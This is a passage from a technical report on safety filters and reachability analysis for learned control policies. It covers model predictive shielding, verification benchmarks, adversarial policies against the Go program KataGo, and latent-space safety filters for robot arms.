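*Model predictive shielding* avoids the optimization by checking each action with one short simulation of a fallback policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback policy brings the system safely into the terminal set within a fixed number of steps. The filter accepts an action if the next state is recoverable and otherwise applies the fallback policy.

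The fallback policy combines a recovery policy, which steers towards the terminal set, with a second policy that keeps the system there. Only the second needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be a neural network, because the filter simulates it from each new state before relying on it. A badly trained recovery policy makes the filter intervene more often but does not make it unsafe.

Bastani tested this on a cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. The learned policy kept the pole within its limits for the 200 steps it was trained on. Over 1,000 steps, it moved the cart well, but almost none of the states it visited were safe. With the filter, every state visited was safe in both the 200-step and 1,000-step runs. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but could not move the cart far, because it could never leave the terminal set.

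The proof applies to these experiments only approximately. An upright pole falls at the slightest push, so Bastani computed a region around the upright position in which a feedback controller keeps the pole balanced. That computation used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so the formal guarantee does not extend to the original dynamics.

### The cost of a weak fallback

Model predictive shielding rejects every state in the fallback policy's failure region, even if a better policy could survive from there. If the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², the car needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 3) = 66.7$ metres to stop from 20 m/s. The filter therefore keeps it at least 66.7 metres away at that speed, although 40 metres would be enough with full braking. The car has to slow to 15.5 m/s to get as close as 40 metres. At 40 m/s, the required distance is 267 metres, compared with 160 under full braking.

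A weak fallback also needs a longer horizon. Braking from 20 m/s at 3 m/s² takes 6.7 seconds instead of 4, so a six-second simulation would limit the car to 18 m/s. Extending the horizon to 6.7 seconds makes 20 m/s possible, but only a better fallback can shorten the 66.7-metre stopping distance. Braking at 4 m/s² reduces it to 50 metres, and braking at 5 m/s² removes the conservative error at this speed.

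A predictive safety filter searches over all plans, so lengthening its horizon can keep reducing how often it rejects safe states, as long as more of them come within reach of the terminal set. It may still reject some safe states at any horizon. For example, if the terminal set contains only parked aircraft, the filter would reject the state of an aircraft that can safely circle forever but has no route to a runway.

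*RECREG* (2026) trains a fallback policy alongside the task policy and finds that an imperfect fallback leads to unnecessary interventions. The set of accepted states grows as the fallback improves. However, the filter relies on a learned estimate of this set, so it may also accept unsafe actions early in training. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a fallback on one GPU took 14 minutes for a simple wheeled robot and 40 minutes for a quadrotor. Each fallback needs to be trained only once, and a hand-designed fallback needs no training.

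### Planning a better recovery

A fallback that only brakes can leave an agent stuck in front of an obstacle it could drive around. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) add a planner that looks for a way to recover while still making progress on the task. When the filter rejects an action, the planner searches five steps ahead and chooses the action sequence with the highest sum of the reward over those steps and a learned estimate of the reward after them. The original fallback must be able to recover from every state along the way. If the planner finds no such sequence, the filter applies the original fallback.

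Each of the planner's actions leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so the planner does not weaken the safety proof. The agent also learns from the planner's actions during training. The fallback policy can hinder learning by repeatedly pushing the agent away from an obstacle before the agent finds a way past.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two versions on eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles. The table shows results for four of them, averaged over five training runs. In the task with two gates, the agent must pass through openings in two rotating circular walls. "Free movement" means the agent can accelerate in any direction, and "two wheels" means it steers by turning its wheels at different speeds.

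| Task | Interventions per episode, standard | Interventions per episode, dynamic | Reward, standard | Reward, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free movement | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two thick gates, free movement | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The separate results for all eight tasks average about 90 interventions per episode for the standard version and 21 for the dynamic one, a 76 per cent reduction. The paper's text gives higher averages, 124.1 and 24.7, which do not match its table. With free movement and two thick gates, most agents trained with the standard version never got past the first gate.

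Three methods without a filter, which only discourage failures during training, averaged between 0 and 12.1 safety violations per episode on these tasks. One of them had no violations on some tasks, but its rewards were negative because it had learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

The planner took 0.4 seconds per step when the filter intervened. Banerjee and colleagues attribute part of this time to unoptimized, single-threaded Python code. Their method also requires a perfect deterministic model that includes how the obstacles move.

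### Using a precomputed kernel in a race

If the terminal set is the entire viability kernel, the search makes no conservative errors even with a horizon of one step. Computing the kernel in advance takes a lot of computation, but it can make the search during operation much faster. Liniger and Lygeros used the kernels described in the section on grids to plan routes for miniature race cars.

Their planner lists sequences of three short movements, each lasting 0.16 seconds, and chooses the one that takes the car furthest along the track. Without a kernel, it discards only sequences that leave the track. With a kernel, it also discards any that enter a state outside the kernel, as soon as this happens, so it has far fewer continuations to check. The ordinary kernel can contain doomed states because of grid errors, while the cautious one treats those errors as a disturbance. Each simulation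 ran for 10,000 time steps:

| Planner | Mean lap time | Steps outside the track limits | Median computing time | Longest computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kernel | 8.77 s | 10 | 43.7 ms | 334 ms |
| Ordinary kernel, 4 cm grid | 8.57 s | 0 | 0.9 ms | 8.0 ms |
| Cautious kernel, 4 cm grid | 8.60 s | 1 | 0.9 ms | 7.5 ms |
| Ordinary kernel, 3 cm grid | 8.39 s | 3 | 0.9 ms | 7.6 ms |
| Cautious kernel, 3 cm grid | 8.41 s | 6 | 1.0 ms | 6.5 ms |

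The kernels made planning more than 40 times faster and shortened the laps. Violations were too rare to rank the planners by safety. But computing the kernels in advance took hours to days, and the lookup tables needed up to 4.4 GB of memory.

With the ordinary kernel on the 4 cm grid, the planner stayed within the track limits even when it looked only two movements ahead, although the mean lap time rose to 8.83 seconds. Looking four movements ahead reduced the lap time only to 8.56 seconds and raised the longest computing time to 114 milliseconds, which was too slow because the controller has to choose a new action every 20 milliseconds.

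### What breaks the guarantee

The induction assumes that the system reaches the state the model predicted. With the worn brakes from the earlier examples, the filter lets the car get as close as 40 metres at 20 m/s, and the stored plan ends in a collision at about 9 m/s. On real miniature cars, Liniger and Lygeros counted 42 violations with the ordinary kernel and 46 with the cautious one in 200 seconds of driving, even though they had added extra distance from the track edges. They attribute the increase over the simulations mainly to differences between the model and the real cars.

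Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for bounded model error by making the limits stricter for later steps of a plan. This leaves room to correct deviations when the filter plans again. At step $i$, they reduce the limits by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\big(1 + \sqrt{\rho} + \dots + \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i-1}\big)$$

The designer chooses $\epsilon$. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can bring the system back towards its plan, and smaller values mean faster correction.

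The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. It learned its model from data, starting with observations near the hanging position. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the limits at the end of a 20-step plan are 38 per cent stricter than at the start. In a longer plan, no state would satisfy them from step 58 on. With an imperfect model, a longer horizon can therefore increase conservative errors instead of reducing them.

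The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, without breaking its limits. The same learning method broke them when run without the filter. Under the theorem, the filter keeps the system safe with a stated probability if the model error is small enough, but there is no formula for how small. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose $\epsilon$ and $\rho$ using random simulations, so the evidence for these values is statistical.

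*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also learns its model from data and accepts states from which the fallback succeeds with high probability. Checking this at every step takes up most of the training time. If the real system leaves the set of states with a valid plan, the optimization may have no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, therefore add a second optimization that steers the system back towards that set. It always has a solution because it penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them.

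Moving obstacles can leave the agent without a terminal safe set, because a pedestrian can walk into even a stopped car. If the failure set includes every contact and pedestrians may walk anywhere, the filter may never find a first plan. An engineer could count only collisions that happen while the car is moving as failures, so that stopping in time is enough. If the pedestrian may walk towards the car at 2 m/s, the required distance at 20 m/s grows from 40 to 48 metres, because the pedestrian can cover 8 metres while the car brakes.

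Stationary obstacles can cause the same problem if the model cannot stop. In the racing study, every movement in the planning model had forward speed. With one arrangement of obstacles, the cautious kernel became empty, but the planner using the ordinary kernel still found a way around them in simulation.

If the solver does not finish in time, the guarantee still holds as long as the filter has another action ready. Bastani's filter can treat an unfinished check as a rejection and apply the fallback, which is safe because the current state is recoverable. A predictive safety filter can continue with its stored plan. Waiting for the solver instead is unsafe. In the racing study, the planner without a kernel took up to 334 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 2 m/s covers 67 centimetres on a track 37 centimetres wide.

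## Finding the states from which a given trained policy fails

The sections so far mostly asked what the best possible policy could avoid. An engineer about to deploy one trained policy also needs its failure region, the states from which that policy fails. The recursion for the capture basin computes this region after one change, which puts the policy's own action in place of the maximum over actions:

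$$V^\pi(s) = \min\Big\{\, l(s),\; \min_d V^\pi\big(f(s,\pi(s),d)\big) \Big\}$$

The computation again starts from $V^\pi = l$, and the failure region consists of the states where the result is zero or negative. In the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, $\max_a \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d)$ becomes $\min_d \nabla V \cdot f(s,\pi(s),d)$. On a grid, this requires only a small change to the code. Kuwajerwala and Chen replace the line of helperOC that picks the best steering with a constant, such as "don't turn", and get a very different set. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

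Without a disturbance, one simulated run shows whether the policy fails from a given state within the chosen horizon. But there are infinitely many states, so simulation cannot check them all, and with a disturbance, each state has many possible runs.

### Which failures a better action would prevent

Suppose a trained policy brakes the car at 5 m/s² within 30 metres of the wall and coasts everywhere else. At 20 m/s the capture basin extends 40 metres from the wall, but the policy fails from every distance. A car that starts 100 metres away coasts to the 30-metre mark, brakes, and hits the wall at 10 m/s.

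A car 35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is in the basin. No action there avoids the wall, so retraining the policy on that state achieves nothing, and something has to slow the car earlier. From 100 metres, a better policy could coast for three seconds and still stop in time. The mistake therefore comes at the 40-metre mark, where this policy keeps coasting into the basin.

Without disturbances, a run can never leave the basin, so every failed run that starts outside it enters exactly once. The engineer can repair the policy's behaviour at or before the step where the run enters, or add a safety filter that acts at that step. If the actual disturbances are milder than the worst case, a run may leave the basin and re-enter it, possibly several times.

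Heim and Spröwitz's condition for a policy to need no repair is that, from every safe state, it chooses only actions that keep the system in the safe set. This is strict for policies that pick actions at random. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of leaving the safe set at each step stays in it for 500 steps in only 0.7 per cent of runs.

### Enclosing every run at once

Set-based verification follows a set of starting states all at once. At each control step, the tool bounds the network's outputs over the current set, then uses those bounds and the dynamics to compute an *enclosure*, a set that contains every possible next state and usually some states that the system cannot reach.

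Suppose a drone flies in a corridor with walls 3 metres to either side of the centre line. At each step, a network moves it by $u(x) = -x/2$, halfway back to the centre. The drone starts at a position $x$ between 1 and 2 metres, so $u$ is between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a next position between 0 and 1.5 metres.

| Step | True range (m) | Enclosure (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
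| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.13 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.06 to 0.13 | −2.44 to 2.63 |
| 5 | 0.03 to 0.06 | −3.75 to 3.84 |

The true range halves at each step, but the enclosure grows by half because the calculation also pairs a drone at 2 metres with the correction for a drone at 1 metre.

For the first four steps, the enclosure lies between the walls. The enclosure contains every real run, so this proves that the drone cannot hit a wall in that time from any of the starting positions. At step 5, the enclosure extends past both walls, and the tool can only report "possibly unsafe", although the drone is within 7 centimetres of the centre. To prove that the policy fails, the tool needs an actual run that fails.

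Splitting the starting range into two halves, as with the boxes in the residual proofs, extends the proof to six steps but doubles the work.

A better remedy is to keep track of which correction belongs to which position. Here $x - x/2$ simplifies to $x/2$, and the enclosure is exact. For larger networks, tools bound the output between two linear functions of the state, or describe the set with polynomials. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *concrete* analysis, which reduces the set to a box after each step, from *symbolic* analysis, which treats several steps as one problem. Symbolic analysis gives tighter sets, but each problem is larger.

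### Benchmarks with up to twelve state variables

An annual competition runs such tools on the same hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, present the latest results, from four tools and 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of them for three of the tools, with times in seconds:

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
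| Cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown, 9.5 |
| Airplane | 12 | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 |
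| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown, 95 | no result listed | unknown, 7.5 |

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each direction. In the docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew so much over the 40 seconds that the result was inconclusive.

The training method can make a policy much easier to verify. In the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained using sets of states instead of single states.

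The proofs cover little of the state space. In the attitude benchmark, the starting box is 0.01 wide in each of six variables, and a region one unit wide in each variable would contain $10^{12}$ such boxes. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

A verdict also applies to the whole control loop, not just the network. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, which treats the same network as reacting continuously, found a run that violates the specification.

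One benchmark is simple enough to compare the policy's failures with the basin by hand. In VerticalCAS, neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending. It fails if their vertical separation is 100 feet or less at any of the next ten one-second steps. Most advisories leave the pilot some choice of acceleration, which acts as a disturbance. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked the middle choice and the worst one. The last column is calculated here from the benchmark's equations, for an aircraft that receives the strongest climb advisory from the first second:

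| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration | Smallest separation with the strongest climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | safe | safe | 111.5 to 115.5 ft |
| 22.5 ft/s | safe | fails | 105.5 to 109.5 ft |
| 25.5 ft/s | fails | fails | 99.5 to 103.5 ft |
| 28.5 ft/s | fails | fails | 91.8 to 95.8 ft |

"Fails" means that at least one start in the range fails. At 28.5 feet per second, every start is in the basin, so no advisory helps and the aircraft would need an earlier warning. At 22.5 feet per second, the networks fail with the worst pilot response, but the strongest climb advisory leaves the pilot no choice of response and keeps the aircraft more than 105 feet apart, so better training could remove that failure. At 25.5 feet per second, only some starts are in the basin, because its edge crosses the range at a separation of about 129.5 feet.

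### Working backward through a network

Forward analysis covers only the chosen starting set. Backward analysis starts from the failure set and looks for every state the policy drives into it, but a neural network cannot simply be run in reverse. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so a zero output could have come from infinitely many inputs, and the network's weight matrices may have no inverse (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*).

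The method runs the network only forward. It first finds every state from which some allowed action leads into the failure set in one step, regardless of which action the network would choose. It then bounds the network's outputs over those states and discards the states from which no output within the bounds leads into the failure set.

Suppose the drone in the corridor can move at most 2 metres per step. Then it can reach the right wall in one step only from positions at least 1 metre to the right of the centre. Between 1 and 3 metres, the network moves the drone left by 0.5 to 1.5 metres, so its next position is below 2.5 metres. No position between the walls therefore leads to the right wall or, by symmetry, to the left one. The backward computation stops after this one step, which proves that the drone never hits a wall from any starting position between them. The forward enclosure used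 equally crude arithmetic and failed at the fifth step.

Backward analysis also helps when trajectories split around an obstacle. Rober and colleagues describe a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A single convex forward enclosure must contain both routes, and therefore the obstacle between them. The backward sets from the obstacle do not touch the starting set, which proves the robot safe.

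For safety, the backward set must contain the whole failure region, so it can err only by including extra states. The first stage allows any action, so its set is one step of $\text{Reach}$, not of the capture basin, and we cannot use it to tell whether another policy would have avoided the failure.

Akinwande and colleagues tighten the backward set by repetition. Their algorithm, DRiPy, computes a box that contains the failing states, bounds the network and the dynamics again over that box alone, and continues until the box stops shrinking much. They compared it with HyBReach-MILP, a method by Rober and colleagues, over five steps backward. These are the results for medium-sized networks:

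| System | State variables | HyBReach-MILP: time | HyBReach-MILP: volume | DRiPy: time | DRiPy: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating arm | 4 | 1.1 s | 0.14 | 5.2 s | 0.04 |
| Simple car | 4 | 4,981 s | 1,700 | 125 s | 42 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 1,903 s | 373,000 | 1,060 s | 125 |

A smaller volume means fewer false alarms. HyBReach-MILP often reached the time limit on the two harder systems, which partly explains its large sets.

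The full strategy, FaBRIC, computes reachable sets forward from the starting set and backward from the failure set, and proves safety if the forward and backward sets do not meet. For the car, 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps took 260 seconds, compared with 1,158 seconds for forward analysis alone. For the cart, adding the backward steps tripled the time.

### Searching for a run that fails

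A search for counterexamples looks for one failing run instead of enclosing all possible runs. It needs only a simulator, so it also works for systems far too large for the tools above.

The simplest search draws random starting states and disturbances, but it works badly when failures are rare. For example, the late-braking policy fails only above 17.3 m/s, so if its tests used speeds only up to 17.4 m/s, about one start in 220 beyond the 30-metre mark would end in a crash. Trying extreme values can be quicker. JuliaReach found the violation in the airplane benchmark by starting from the highest value of every variable.

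Optimisation uses the safety margin to guide the search:

$$\min_{s_0,\; d_0, d_1, \dots}\; \min_t\; l(s_t)$$

The late-braking car stops 20 metres from the wall if it arrives at 10 m/s, 7.5 metres away at 15 m/s and 1.1 metres away at 17 m/s. An optimiser that minimises this distance reaches the failing speeds even if no earlier test ended in a crash. However, it can get stuck at a near miss if the failing states are elsewhere. *Quality-diversity* methods reduce this risk by keeping many different candidates instead of only the best one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses such a method, MADRID, which needs no gradients or training, to find situations in which a multi-agent policy does badly.

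A third approach freezes the policy and trains a second agent, the adversary, to make it fail. The frozen policy is part of the adversary's environment, so training the adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. ISAACS, described in the section on neural networks, instead trains the policy and the adversary together.

### A trained adversary against a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In this report's terms, a lost game is the failure and the opponent's moves are the disturbance.

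KataGo learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary's tree search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network to predict the move. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then against versions that searched more positions before each move.

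Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into passing too early. After they added a rule that forbids such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the protected version and obtained a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also beats KataGo without the rule:

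| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the paper's adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

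KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. Its value function was too optimistic, and its tree search usually corrected the error too late. A search for counterexamples guided by KataGo's own estimates would therefore have found few near misses to follow.

Human amateurs beat the adversary. Other moves avoid the loss against this opponent, so KataGo loses because of the moves it chooses. We cannot say whether the positions before the trap are in the capture basin, because the basin is defined against the best possible opponent and nobody has computed perfect play for Go.

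The adversary also beat other Go programs without further training, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Defences against the Go attack

KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against the new version, even when that version searched only 32 positions per move. After further training against the new version, the adversary won 47 per cent of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing a ring of stones.

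Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different network design. New adversaries beat all three defences. The table shows results for the first two:

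| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

These results come from different adversaries, so the rows do not isolate the effect of search. The attack with a 91 per cent win rate was a new one that leads KataGo to give away two stones, and it works less well when KataGo searches more. The other attacks all capture a ring, with variations that humans find no harder to defend against.

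The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The adversary that won 42 per cent of games after the nine rounds used 26 per cent as much computation as the defended program, although the one that won 81 per cent used less than 5 per cent. The transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same weaknesses.

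Ordinary matches do not measure this weakness. In a card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that played about evenly against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The comparison used only one training run per agent.

### When the search finds nothing

A failing run proves that the policy fails from that state, at least in the simulator, but it doesn't show how large the failure region is. A search that finds no failure proves less, and what it proves depends on the method. If independent random runs all succeed, they give a statistical bound on the failure rate for states drawn in the same way, as the section on checking a learned basin explains. An optimiser or a trained adversary chooses its states, so finding no failure gives no such bound. An adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on the best possible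 opponent's.

In the nine rounds of training, for example, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, which could have suggested that those versions were robust. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat every version, even when KataGo searched many positions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

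They therefore measure robustness partly by the computation needed to train a successful adversary. An unsuccessful attack shows only that one training method failed with one computation budget. If an enclosure of the reachable states does not intersect the failure set, no attack from the starting set can succeed within the modelled dynamics and horizon. The competition's tools have achieved this only for systems with at most twelve state variables and networks of at most a thousand neurons.

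## Reachability inside a learned world model

The methods so far need a measured state and a way to compute the next one, from equations or a simulator. A robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles has neither. Its cameras show the outside of the bag but not the sweets inside, and writing equations for soft packaging, loose sweets and a gripper in contact would be extremely difficult. There is still a capture basin, because once the robot has yanked the closed end of the bag upward hard enough, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, even though none has fallen out yet.

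*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) estimates this basin from camera images. Its *latent safety filter* runs the reachability computation inside a world model, a network that learns from recordings to predict what happens after an action. The world model represents each situation as a *latent state* $z$, a list of numbers it computes from the images.

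### From images to an override

The filter has five parts:

1. An *encoder* combines the current images with the model's previous prediction $\hat z_t$ into the latent state $z_t$.
2. A *latent dynamics model* predicts the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and an action $a_t$.
3. A *failure classifier* gives each latent state a score $l(z)$, which serves as the safety margin.
4. A value function $V(z)$ and an avoiding policy learn from runs that the dynamics model predicts, usually called *imagined* runs.
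5. An override rule checks each action that the agent proposes.

The classifier needs only images that people have labelled as showing a failure or not, such as Skittles on the table. With $N_s$ safe images and $N_f$ failures, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\; m - l(z)\} \;+\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{\text{failures}} \max\{0,\; m + l(z)\}$$

The loss is zero when every safe image scores at least $m$ and every failure image scores at most $-m$. An engineer can therefore specify a spill with labelled images instead of a formula. But the score doesn't measure distance to failure, so it can stay near $m$ until the sweets fall out and then drop to $-m$.

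The value function uses the safety Bellman equation with the averaging discount from the section on neural networks. Latent states replace measured ones, and the value after an action is an average over the next latent states that the dynamics model predicts. Each imagined run starts from a recorded image. In the first experiment, the runs lasted only 25 steps because longer ones drift from anything in the recordings.

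The filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the avoiding policy takes over. In theory the threshold is zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 or 0.4 to allow for errors. The higher threshold also offsets part of the optimistic error caused by discounting. In the earlier example with margins of +1 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of 0.3 lets the filter detect failures up to about 104 steps away instead of 69.

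The equation averages over possible next states instead of taking the worst one, so a rare failure can have little effect on the result when most outcomes are safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several samples as a more cautious alternative.

Even an exact solution of this equation would describe only runs simulated by the world model. It would hold for the real robot only if the encoder kept all the information that matters for safety, the dynamics model predicted correctly and the classifier recognized every failure. Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal assurance for their implementation, so the evidence of how it behaves outside the model comes from experiments.

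### Comparison with a filter that has the true state

Their first test is simple enough for a grid solution. A simulated car drives at 1 m/s, turns at up to 1.25 radians per second and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, each step consisting of an image and the car's heading. Its latent state has 544 numbers, while the true state has three. A second filter received the true state, dynamics and margin, and learned its value function with the same software. The first two rows are calculated here from the published shares of all states:

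| | Filter with the true state | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|
| Doomed states classified as safe | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Safe states classified as doomed | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| $F_1$ score for safe states | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Safe starts from which the avoiding policy survives | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The $F_1$ score, which combines both kinds of error, is almost the same. The image-based filter made fewer optimistic errors, but its avoiding policy failed from more of the safe starting states, so classifying states accurately does not guarantee a good action in each one.

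This is a favourable case for the world model, because random driving covered the small area well. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the recordings, the filter classified states as doomed if only a right turn would avoid the obstacle. That error is conservative, but gaps in the data can also make the filter classify doomed states as safe.

### Toppling blocks and spilled Skittles

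In a second simulation, a robot arm must lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over, so a rule against collisions would not describe the failure. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The table gives results from 50 starting positions. The risk-based filter uses the same world model and classifier but estimates the probability of a future failure.

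| Filter | Block lifted safely | Red block fell | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk-based, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk-based, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 to 10, a difference small enough that chance may account for part of it. It is much clearer that the risk-based filter is sensitive to its limit.

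For the Skittles experiment, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs of a real arm: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which it lifted the bag safely and 150 in which it spilled some. The latent state consisted of about 98,000 numbers. They then tested two policies trained on human demonstrations. One had trained with a sealed bag and learned to lift it by the closed end. It spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle, and the fourth lost 24 per cent of the bag's contents. The filter did not hinder the other policy, which had learned a safe grip and lost one Skittle in its test runs both with and without the filter.

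The same filter worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, none of which appeared in the recordings. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder encoded the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, and that the dynamics model predicted they would move like one.

### Safe outcomes that the model invents

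A world model can also predict an escape that is physically impossible. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car that must avoid two regions but never enters one of them in the training data. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into that region, the car vanishes and reappears in a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions wrongly rates driving there as safe.

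Their remedy counts unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. If $u$ is the disagreement, the new margin is

$$\tilde l = \min\big\{\, l(z),\; \kappa\,(\epsilon - u) \big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. A state now belongs to the failure set if the classifier marks it or if $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The reachability computation then also finds the states from which the robot cannot avoid entering unfamiliar territory.

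The disagreement measure must be computed from the state and action together, because the invented outcome is itself an ordinary-looking latent state. Seo and colleagues tested this with 1,000 recordings that contained no failures. The value function classified 44 per cent of doomed states as safe when it relied on a detector that checked only for unusual latent states, compared with 5 per cent when it used the disagreement measure.

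They set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm on runs like the recorded ones, but not how many unfamiliar transitions it misses, since there are no examples of those to calibrate on. In the same test, raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 increased the share of doomed states classified as safe from 5 to 57 per cent.

In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, in 30 per cent with the original latent filter and in 20 per cent with the new, uncertainty-aware filter. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1 to 8 per cent, and the new filter intervened about five times as often as the original. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, and fewer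 replays ended in failure with the new filter than with the original.

### Predictions that are wrong without disagreement

Networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch on which a simulated car moved 50 per cent faster than in any recording. The disagreement measure stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues, which checks the network's values only against each other, also failed, recording no error for several steps after the car reached the patch.

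Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state that the encoder computes one step later. The prediction error is $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$. Adaptive conformal inference turns past errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$, and the filter uses the lowest value it can find within that radius of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min\big\{\, V(z) : \|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max}) \big\}$$

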